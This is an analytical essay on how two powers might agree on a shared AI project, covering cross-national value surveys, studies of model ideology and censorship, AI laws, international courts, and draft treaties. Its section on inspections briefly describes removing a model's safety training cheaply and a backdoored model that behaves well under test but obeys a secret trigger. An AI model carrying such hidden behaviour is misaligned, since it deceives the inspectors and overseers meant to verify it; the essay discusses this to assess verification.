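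Australia still got most of what it wanted, since Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic. Both countries could accept the outcome because whaling near Japan doesn't threaten Australia. But a project that left a joint AI programme would take its engineers and perhaps a copy of the system. What it built at home could affect people everywhere.

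## How far countries differ in values and in the procedures they trust

Australia and Japan disagreed about whether whaling is wrong, but both argued their case before the International Court of Justice. The United States and France each withdrew a general commitment to let other countries sue them there, although they have much in common morally with many of the countries that still accept the court. How far two countries differ in values is therefore a poor guide to whether they would trust the same judge, so projects A and B need to know both how far their values differ and whether they would trust the same judge.

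### What people value

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about morality, family and religion since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to measure how widely national averages were spread on the 40 social values questions that appeared in every round. The spread grew for 27 of the 40. It grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent for euthanasia, and 42 per cent for whether obedience is an important quality in a child.

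When Australia and Pakistan first took part in the survey, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis said obedience was important. In the latest round, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent. Countries can also become less alike while moving in the same direction. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, and people in both became more accepting of homosexuality. But on a scale from 0 to 1, average acceptance rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

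Countries diverged most on how far individuals may depart from what their family or community expects. That is fairly close to A and B's dispute over whether a machine should obey a government, although a parent who wants obedient children may not want an obedient AI.

The overall trend is weaker than in these examples. Across all 40 questions, time had a small standardised effect (0.17) on the spread of values between countries. Among the 33 countries with data from all three decades, values moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s.

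Forethought reads the same survey more hopefully, as a sign that moral views have broadly been converging on liberal democratic ones, though it doubts that this will continue. Jackson and Medvedev found that values converged mainly among neighbouring countries. The link between being near each other and having similar values roughly doubled over the period, from 0.16 to 0.35. If this trend continues, A and B may find it easier to agree with the countries around them than with each other.

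The survey may exaggerate or hide some differences because its questions don't mean the same thing everywhere. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a 2016 warning by Alemán and Woods that the survey's value scales don't support meaningful comparisons between countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. Many of the comparisons that matter most for international AI projects are of this kind.

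### Disagreement inside countries

Researchers also dispute how much nationality shapes values. According to Wightman and colleagues' summary, Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations shape values more strongly than demographic differences inside them do. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement has grown within some countries and shrunk within others, with no general trend. They also found that countries whose citizens agree with each other, such as Sweden, Norway, China and Ghana, tend to have values further from the rest of the world's. Governments of such countries may therefore find concessions especially hard to defend at home.

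Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, asked website visitors to choose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes failed. The visitors made nearly 40 million decisions. Their strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character was 49 percentage points more likely to survive than an old one.

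The 130 countries with at least 100 participants fell into three clusters:

- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and has a much weaker preference for sparing the young.
- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, and has a weaker preference for sparing people over pets.

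These clusters don't match political alliances, since Japan is grouped with Saudi Arabia and France with Latin America. They differ mostly in the strength of their preferences, and differences in strength are easier to compromise on than a disagreement over whether to refuse or obey.

Nearly half a million participants also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religious views. None of these traits changed any preference by as much as 0.1, on a scale where the preference for the young was 0.49, and none reversed a preference. People within a country may still have disagreed, but these six traits explain little of their disagreement. The participants were volunteers who had found a website, so they were probably younger and more interested in technology than other people in their countries.

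Governments don't always share their public's preferences. In 2017 a German government commission said that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age, though most participants would have wanted them to. When A's government says that its people could never accept Y, B might reasonably ask for evidence.

### What the models value

Companies in both China and the United States have already built models that answer moral questions. If these models reflected national values, A's and B's systems might begin with values as different as those of their governments.

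Chinese and American AI models don't seem to differ much in general morality. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that thousands of people in both countries had already answered. All 20 models answered more like Americans. On 19 questions from the World Values Survey, their similarity to American participants was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese participants, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese made its answers only slightly more like those of Chinese participants.

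The models' American lean came mainly from a strong concern about harm and from views on a few subjects, including homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment. The questions about authority and loyalty, which are closer to A and B's dispute, didn't contribute to the lean. Without those questions, the models leaned further toward American participants relative to Chinese ones.

Haslett and colleagues suggest that the lean comes from training on mostly English text, and perhaps on the output of American models. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may differ. Their results also show how much people vary within a country. On one questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

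Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

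Models from companies in the same country also differed clearly. Google's model favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's favoured those associated with national sovereignty and self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's.

The two results are compatible if Chinese developers accept the moral views their models learn from the training data but intervene on politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) similarly argues that a model's apparent political bias depends on the test.

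Other evidence fits this explanation. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused to answer much more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors, but the difference shrank on less sensitive questions. CEIAS, a research institute on Asia, puts the refusal rates at 30 to 60 per cent for Chinese models and no more than 3 per cent for Western ones.

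Newer models may refuse less and slant their answers more. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested seven Chinese and two foreign models that answer questions about images. The Chinese models followed the Chinese state's framing in 12.9 per cent of answers, compared with 4 per cent for the foreign models. The Chinese models did so in 18.7 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts and 7.1 per cent of answers to English ones. When the images were harmless, the rate was 3.5 per cent. The size of the gap between Chinese and foreign models depended on which judge scored the answers, and two foreign models are a small comparison group.

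State influence can also reach a rival's models by accident. Fortune (2026) reports a study in *Nature* in which several American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates between 3 and nearly 10 per cent. So to find out what their shared system has absorbed, A and B will have to test it on politically sensitive questions in both languages.

### Values that governments write into law

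Chinese developers shape their models' political output partly because the law requires it. Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires services to uphold core socialist values and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS.

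A related national standard gives developers a reason to replace refusals with slanted answers. It requires models to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions but no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history.

Article 4 also requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief and sex, and to respect privacy and reputation. Much of this resembles EU law. Unlike EU law, Article 4 also protects the state from what a model might say.

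The EU's AI Act focuses more on protecting people from what others, including governments, might do with AI. Its first article refers to fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned practices such as harmful social scoring and predicting from someone's personality or profile alone that they will commit a crime. It also restricts police use of live facial recognition, with exceptions for serious crimes. Article 27 will require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use many high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

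President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts. The order presents neutrality as the absence of ideology, but Buyl and colleagues argue that what counts as neutral is cultural and ideological. China's regulators could say that their rules also keep harmful ideology out.

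These laws set out the values each government wants in chatbots, but none of them would settle A and B's dispute, because each leaves out many of the systems that would matter most in a conflict. The EU's act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. China's measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not systems that institutions develop for their own use. The American order lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems.

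### Who accepts a judge in advance

About 75 of the 193 UN members have declarations in force that accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, many with reservations. Other states that have accepted it can sue them there without a special agreement.

| Country | General acceptance | Some important exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ended in 1986 | Matters it considered domestic |
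| China | None (in 1972 Beijing rejected an earlier government's declaration) | |
| Russia | None | |
| France | Ended in 1974 | National defence |
| Britain | Yes | Commonwealth countries, and nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers take part |
| Germany | Yes | Military deployments abroad |
| India | Yes | Commonwealth countries, armed conflict and borders |
| Japan | Yes | Living resources of the sea |

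Power explains this list better than culture does, at least among the most powerful countries. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts the court's jurisdiction, and it has excluded the subject on which losing would harm it most. Culture doesn't explain the list very well, because countries with a shared heritage have made different choices. Japan accepts the court's jurisdiction, while China and South Korea don't, although all three have a Confucian heritage. The United States doesn't accept it either, although American law grew out of English law.

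If A and B each excluded national security in similar terms, their procedure might cover nothing important. The ICJ's rules discourage this a little, because a state can use its opponent's reservations as well as its own. When France sued Norway over unpaid loans in the 1950s, Norway got the case dismissed by relying on a French reservation that excluded matters France considered domestic. Under a similar rule, A would have to consider that B could also use any exclusion A wrote for itself.

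Legal tradition has some effect on whether countries accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Emilia Justyna Powell and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell, in *The International Court of Justice and the World's Three Legal Systems* (2007), found that countries with civil law, the tradition of continental Europe, were more likely to accept it than countries with common law or Islamic law. They argue that civil-law governments can better predict how the court will behave because its rules resemble civil law. Among the countries that accepted, those with common law attached the most reservations and those with Islamic law the fewest.

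Powell (not Robert Powell, whose theory of commitment problems is described earlier) later did a separate study of Islamic-law states, which are countries with Muslim majorities where Islamic law is a substantial part of the legal system. In *Islamic Law States and Peaceful Resolution of Territorial Disputes* (2015), she found that states with more secular features in their legal systems were more drawn to arbitration and courts. Those whose law relies more on religious principles preferred mediation and conciliation, in which a third party helps but can't impose an outcome. Islamic legal thought has long valued *sulh*, a reconciliation that both sides agree to.

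Countries that prefer mediation may still accept a court's judgment once mediation has failed. Qatar and Bahrain took their dispute over islands and waters to the International Court of Justice after years of unsuccessful Saudi mediation, and both accepted its judgment in 2001.

### Mediation as an alternative

China's government generally prefers to settle disputes through consultation between the parties rather than through a ruling by outsiders. It insisted on bilateral talks over the South China Sea, then rejected the 2016 award. In May 2025, 33 countries signed a convention in Hong Kong to found the International Organization for Mediation, which China had promoted. It can mediate disputes between states, between a state and a foreign investor, and between companies. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented it as a way to get beyond the idea that one side must lose for the other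 to win.

Mediation has advantages for disputes about values. B would not have to let a foreign court declare its morality inferior, and a mediator could look for concessions that no judge can order. But either side can reject the mediator's proposal, so mediation doesn't give A and B the thing they need, an outcome that the losing side must accept. If the talks fail, the system still has to respond to the government's order, and whoever runs it decides how.

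This also makes mediation attractive to the stronger party. A smaller country facing China may want judges because they can ignore the difference in size, while China gives up very little by offering to talk. The same would be true of A, whatever its culture, because A would do better than the other side if talks failed. China's preference may come from both tradition and power, and we can't tell from its record on mediation alone how much each matters.

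Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, one state can require another to take part in conciliation over some disputes, although neither has to accept the conciliators' proposals. In March 2002, two months before Timor-Leste became independent, Australia excluded maritime boundaries from the disputes over which other countries could take it to court. Timor-Leste started compulsory conciliation in 2016. Australia objected that the conciliation commission had no authority to proceed, but took part after losing that argument. The two countries signed a boundary treaty in March 2018.

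A and B could, for example, borrow this and require six months of conciliation before sending any question still open to a tribunal or a lottery. The side that dislikes courts would get a serious attempt at agreement, and the side that fears endless talks would get a deadline. How each side approached conciliation would still depend on what it expected from the final step. If A thought the tribunal favoured X, it would have little reason to concede anything in the first six months.

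### What makes losing tolerable

Voters regularly lose to people whose values they reject, so surveys of them offer some guidance about which procedures B could accept. *Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson and four colleagues, brings together surveys from many democracies. People who had voted for losing parties were usually less satisfied with democracy and less trusting of government than those who had voted for the winners.

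The gap was generally wider in newer democracies. Losers in older democracies have seen their side return to power and may believe it can do so again. Repeated losses weakened this confidence. A and B would start like a new democracy, with no experience of losing to each other under shared rules. They could gain that experience by settling small disputes first, as long as the same side didn't keep losing.

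Institutions also affect how satisfied winners and losers are with democracy. Anderson and Christine Guillory showed in *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy* (1997), a study of 11 European countries, that losers were more satisfied where power was shared, for example through coalitions and proportional representation, while winners were more satisfied where the majority could govern alone. This suggests that a guaranteed minimum for B would take something away from A if A won. A would have to value B's compliance enough to accept that loss.

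These surveys measured satisfaction, and even dissatisfied voters nearly always obey the new government. The surveys also came from democracies, so they provide little evidence of how officials in a one-party state would regard an outcome they couldn't reverse at the next election.

### How much is misunderstanding

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues from Britain and China, argues that people often underestimate how much of the distrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstandings rather than fundamental disagreements. One of its examples is China's social credit system, which Western commentators have often described as a single score that governs every citizen's life, when it was a collection of separate schemes. The paper recommends translating more documents and exchanging more researchers.

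If this is right, some differences should shrink when researchers measure them directly, and some do. The self-driving car study found shared preferences in very different countries. China's Article 4 also protects against discrimination, which readers who know it only for socialist values would miss. A and B might find that both would forbid their system to help persecute people for their ethnicity or religion, and they could put that in writing before arguing about the rest.

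But many of the differences appear when people report their own views. Australians and Pakistanis disagreed about divorce and obedience when answering for themselves, so that gap doesn't depend on how well they understand each other. The surveys didn't include questions about what foreigners think, so they can't be used to measure how much the two sides exaggerate their differences. The claim about misunderstanding is plausible for the public argument about AI, where each side knows the other mostly through headlines, but less plausible for governments that employ translators and intelligence services.

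The remaining dispute over X and Y is about goals. A wants a machine that can refuse a government's orders, and B doesn't. Each could describe the other's position accurately, so better translation wouldn't resolve the dispute, though it might reduce the number of orders they disagree about.

Their disagreement about who may judge is easier to work on. Where it comes from legal tradition, as in Powell's studies, they could start with conciliation and choose judges trained in both traditions. These changes won't help much if the disagreement comes from power. Within two years of being sued by Nicaragua, the United States announced that it would end its 40-year acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. France withdrew its own acceptance soon after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests. Culture changes too slowly to explain these decisions, and it can't explain why China rejects arbitration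 of maritime disputes but accepts it in trade. These governments accepted judges when they expected to gain from doing so.

Power can even change values. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so compliance became acceptance, in the sense used for A and B. A might find this reassuring, since B's resentment of X could fade within a few generations, but B might see it as another reason not to sign, because it would be risking its descendants' convictions as well as the decision.

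## Charters proposed for a shared AI project

A charter for a shared AI project has to offer terms that a leading power would want to sign. Researchers have published several drafts, but no government has adopted one. Each draft has to specify who can be a member, who makes decisions and by what majority, what protects a member that loses a vote, and how a member can leave.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a plan for a group of democratic countries to build AGI together. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead propose a halt led by the United States and China, because they don't want anyone to build superintelligence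 until people know how to do it safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a limit on AI development should end, assuming that China and the members of NATO have signed it.

| | American-led project | Halt led by the US and China | Five-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders; others, including China, can buy in later | Any country | NATO members and China |
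| Who decides | Member countries, by investment | The US and China, at least at first | The signatories |
| Majority | Over half, or two-thirds on major decisions | Consensus | Agreement of all, or of a chosen few |
| Protection for losers | Founders can shut down the data centres | A veto, for the US and China | Expiry, or withdrawal in an emergency |
| Leaving | No clause | 12 months' notice, and the loss of large chip clusters | Four months' notice |

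### An American majority

The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought left out China because it presumed that the United States would refuse, and left out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later.

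The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 per cent, whether or not they joined. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which could buy shares but not vote.

The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company does the work, when to release a model, and what limits to put on the model's constitution, the document that describes how it should behave. The two-thirds rule seems to seriously limit American power, but it does little for countries outside the founding group, because the nine founders together have 67 per cent of the votes. China could buy every share on sale, win the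 support of every other country outside the founding group, and still be unable to block a decision that the founders agreed on.

The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States at first. If only the founders' shares counted until others bought in, the United States would start with 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent. Forethought's summary of the plan avoids this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine could stop a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement, and without it the other founders might have no say in the early years, when the project would probably make its most important choices.

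The founders would also have some physical control. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, decrypting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. According to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the plan, the United States might well reject the switches, and each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

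In return, members would stop training large models outside the project without its approval. If they kept this promise, no member could use A's fallback of finishing a rival system alone. But enforcing the project's rules is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the vote, which is impossible without American votes once all the shares are in use. If the United States secretly trained a rival model, it could veto the penalty, and the draft has no tribunal that would hear the other members' appeal.

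### An American and a Chinese veto

The MIRI draft follows an earlier one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which also borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Any country could join, but an Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Either could veto the decisions of the technical body that sets the limits on training. Other countries would take on the same duties without a vote, though the two powers could invite some of them onto the council. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI and lets the agreement be changed quickly.

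Neither power could be outvoted, which should make the agreement easier for both to sign but would also make it hard to rule against either of them. Any party may complain about another, which then has five days to explain itself before the council decides whether there was a violation. The council decides by consensus, so China could presumably block a finding against itself. It could certainly block a surprise inspection of its own sites, because the draft explicitly requires consensus for those inspections.

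Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but the convention has the opposite default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusers would be embarrassed if inspectors failed to confirm their claims.

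If the council can't agree, the draft allows the parties to take what it calls protective actions. A country with credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence may sabotage or bomb the hardware as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. The council reviews the attack afterwards. A small country could hardly use this right against a large one. If the United States and China disagreed about the evidence, one of them could end up deciding whether to attack a nuclear power.

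### How Intelsat used votes and arbitrators

Forethought took much of its plan from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the money and technology to build the network alone. It chose to work with partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a network on other countries would have spoiled that.

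In 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But on 14 kinds of important decision it needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions while they bargained, but couldn't block them for ever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

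This kind of temporary veto might suit A and B when a decision can't wait. It gives the losing side time to seek concessions but no power to stop the project.

The United States got its early majority in Intelsat by promising to renegotiate. A permanent treaty that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and began moving management of the network from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat. All sides had expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States cared most about the early choices, such as what type of satellite to use. Forethought admits that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

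Intelsat's members also agreed to send legal disputes to binding arbitration, first in a supplementary agreement of 1965 and then in the permanent treaty. Arbitrators could rule that one of Intelsat's governing bodies had exceeded its powers, but they couldn't substitute a policy of their own. A member that lost a vote on which satellite to buy could challenge the result only if the vote had broken the rules. This protected the minority from cheating while leaving policy to the majority. A and B could probably copy this part of Intelsat most easily.

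The members wrote Intelsat's purpose into its treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971), rather than leaving it to votes or arbitrators. Article III committed Intelsat to providing public telecommunications to all parts of the world without discrimination, and excluded military services from the specialised services it could offer. Members that wanted extra satellites for their own purposes could pay for them themselves if the others wouldn't adopt them. A and B don't have this option, because separate versions wouldn't settle their dispute.

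### Rival claims in Antarctica

A treaty can also leave a dispute undecided. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. Britain tried to take the other two to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but they refused. Four years later all three signed the Antarctic Treaty, along with the United States, the Soviet Union and seven other countries.

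Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, no country gives up its claim or has to recognise another country's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does can strengthen or weaken a claim. Britain can therefore let Chile run a research station on land that both claim without worrying that a court will later treat Britain's silence as consent.

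The treaty's other rules fit this truce. The countries most active in Antarctic research make decisions unanimously, and disputes go to court only if everyone involved agrees. Each of these countries may send observers into any station at any time, so American and Soviet observers had the right to enter each other's bases during the Cold War. Under the MIRI draft, both countries would have to agree to each surprise inspection.

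A clause like Article IV would help whichever of A and B lost the dispute. If B spent ten years running option X, the version that refuses certain government orders, A couldn't cite those years as proof that B had come to accept X. B could comply without conceding the argument, and A would give up very little by agreeing to the clause.

Setting the whole question aside would be much harder. Scientists can study ice without knowing who owns it, but a mining company needs to know whose permission it needs. In 1988, Antarctica's governing countries agreed on a convention to regulate mining, but Australia and France turned against it, and in 1991 the countries agreed to ban mining instead. A and B could similarly bar their system from carrying out any order that a government gives against its own citizens, but that is what A wants.

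### What inspectors would miss

All three AI proposals limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025. For training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to give written approval at the site. Forethought's limit for outside projects is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than Scher and colleagues' limit, because it is meant to prevent a serious rival rather than to stop progress.

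To make the limit enforceable, countries would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, they would have to move these clusters to declared sites that foreign inspectors could visit. Cheating with a cluster small enough to avoid the reporting requirement would be slow. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

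Large-scale cheating would be hard to hide. A data centre with more than 10,000 AI chips usually shows up in satellite images, gives off a lot of heat and needs heavy power lines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. Inspectors could also compare the declared chips with manufacturers' sales records and interview staff. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad.

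Improved methods are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the group with 16 H100s could train it in a week. The draft therefore also bans some research. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so inspectors could interview many of them. But a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

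None of these checks is designed for the breach A would fear most. If the procedure picked X, B could break the ruling by copying the finished system and retraining it to obey. This might take very little computing power. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one chip and less than $200.

A could test the system B was running, but B might have trained it to refuse during tests and obey orders that carried a secret code. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can keep such hidden behaviour through the standard safety training meant to remove it. A would do better to make sure that B never had a complete copy of the system, for example by splitting the key to the weights, as Forethought suggests. A would also need to know which version each chip was running. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant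 chips will eventually help to show how they are being used, but expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until then.

### Leaving the agreement, and ending it

An agreement can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a member wants to leave. Finke examined how members could end or leave earlier agreements, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that stated when its purpose would be achieved. Their exit clauses mostly deal with unhappy members. In 2002 the United States used one to leave a treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still don't recognise its departure. Under the naval treaty, one member's notice ended the agreement for everybody, so the limits lapsed two years after Japan gave notice in 1934.

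Finke distinguishes between ending an agreement and relaxing it, for example by raising the limit on computing in steps. Either way, members need a test for when it is safe to go ahead:

- A fixed date is easy to check, but has no connection to the danger. AI developers would also spend the last months preparing to race.
- A rule based on the absence of accidents would tempt anyone who wanted to keep the limits to cause one.
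- A council of experts could look at the actual risks, but its members might worry less about mass unemployment than a government does, or more about AI escaping human control. Governments that deferred to it would be handing over a value judgement along with the technical one.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the signatories can't agree on those conditions in time, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its limits stay in place until both the United States and China agree to change them.

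These defaults favour different countries. Under Finke's plan, a country that wants to race can wait five years and then refuse an extension. Under the MIRI draft, a country that benefits from the halt can prolong it by refusing to lift it. The country in the lead would probably prefer Finke's version and its rival would prefer MIRI's, even if they agreed about how dangerous AI was.

They would also disagree about how much notice a member must give before the limits stop applying to it. Finke suggests four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But Finke also puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If A gave four months' notice, B would probably still be behind when the limits stopped applying to A.

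Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement. It would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A country that obeyed these terms would lose its fallback outside the agreement, but a country determined to leave may ignore them. Finke assumes that signatories can't switch off each other's chips, so they would keep their word mainly for fear of a bad reputation.

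Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a member of such a treaty can leave on its own only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. B would therefore first have to argue that it had a legal right to leave.

A joint project must also decide who keeps what it has built when a member leaves. The government in Taiwan needed to give only three months' notice to leave Intelsat in 1976. The remaining members of a satellite network can buy out a departing member's share, but the remaining members of an AI project may never be sure that a departing country has deleted its copy of the model.

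### Who decides what the system is for

The MIRI draft postpones this question. In its last stage, the world builds superintelligence safely, but the draft includes no method for deciding what that superintelligence should do. Finke's plan covers only when development may resume.

Forethought's draft does better, because it makes limits on the model's constitution a major decision and gives an example: the system shouldn't be loyal to any single country or person. It also promises cooperating countries that nobody will use the project's AI to violate a country's sovereignty or persecute people within its borders. A and B's dispute arises when these two promises conflict. If a government orders the system to help persecute its own citizens, obeying would break the promise about persecution, and B would say that refusing breaks the one about sovereignty. Under Forethought's voting rules, the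 founders could settle this dispute even if every other country disagreed.

A and B could leave a good deal to a procedure without first resolving that conflict. What each would hand over depends on how bad the worst ruling could be:

| Decision | Who could make it | Why a loser might tolerate the result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a training run broke the limit | Inspectors from both sides | Each side can check the measurements |
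| Urgent changes to the limit | A technical body, for 30 days | Either side can refuse to make the change permanent |
| Whether the project's managers exceeded their powers | Arbitrators | The loser can still argue about policy |
| Whether an order is on an agreed list of forbidden ones | Arbitrators from both legal traditions | Both sides approved the list |
| What goes on the list | A and B, unanimously | Neither side can lose |
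| What the system does with orders not on the list | A and B, unless they agree on a procedure | Only a strong minimum guarantee would make a loss bearable |

The 30-day rule comes from the MIRI draft and the arbitrators' limited role from Intelsat. The member countries would probably also keep control of military uses, the admission of new members and changes to the treaty. Governments have excluded similar subjects from the jurisdiction of international courts, and the proposals for a shared AI project give them little reason to change that practice.

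Arbitrators who interpret the list could gradually extend it to cases that B never meant to include. The United States made a similar complaint about the appeal judges at the World Trade Organization. A and B could limit the damage by letting either side suspend a surprising interpretation for a few months while they renegotiated the wording. The suspension would need a fixed end date, because otherwise it would become another veto.

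If A and B keep the last decision in the table for themselves and then fail to agree, somebody still has to train the system. Under Forethought's plan, the project hires a company to train it, and a simple majority settles anything that isn't a major decision. The United States would have that majority, so it would decide many of the details of how the system responded to governments. B would need the charter to specify what the system does until the members agree, and it should expect A to bargain as hard over that temporary rule as over X and Y.

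A veto for each side would prevent either from losing outright, but it would reduce the leader's advantage. In the earlier example, A could get 4 points by leaving and B could get 1, and the Nash solution gave X a 65 per cent chance. Suppose they sign a halt that neither can end alone, and continuing it is worth 3 points to each. If they then bargain over what to build, the Nash solution gives X a 50 per cent chance, and A expects 5 points instead of 6.5. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement. A would sign only if it thought a race was much more dangerous than its original 4 points for leaving imply.

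Introducing the agreement in stages would make it easier to start. The MIRI draft describes a path that begins with joint declarations and exchanges of information, adds advance notice of large training runs, and imposes binding limits only later. Before making large promises, each side could see whether the other had kept small ones. Meanwhile, companies would keep training stronger models and chips would spread to more places, making the later stages harder to verify.

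Staging could also leave the hardest bargaining until the weaker side had lost its influence. Forethought's treaty is interim and is to be replaced within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might control the most powerful technology in history and have no need to offer better terms. B would be safer if the original treaty set a fixed date for the American share of the vote to fall to 40 per cent, because A would then have to break a promise to keep its majority.

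A guaranteed minimum for the loser can greatly strengthen its reasons to comply, though the winner has to give something up to provide it. The guarantee is worth much less if the winner can withdraw it. Forethought's proposal offers countries outside the project a share of its profits, access to its models and the promise about sovereignty, but they would have to rely on the project's members to honour these commitments. The loser would be better protected by something already under its control, such as chips on its own territory or part of the key to the weights. The proposal gives both only to the founders. China could join later and buy shares but would get neither, even though it is the country most likely to disagree with the founders about what the system is for.

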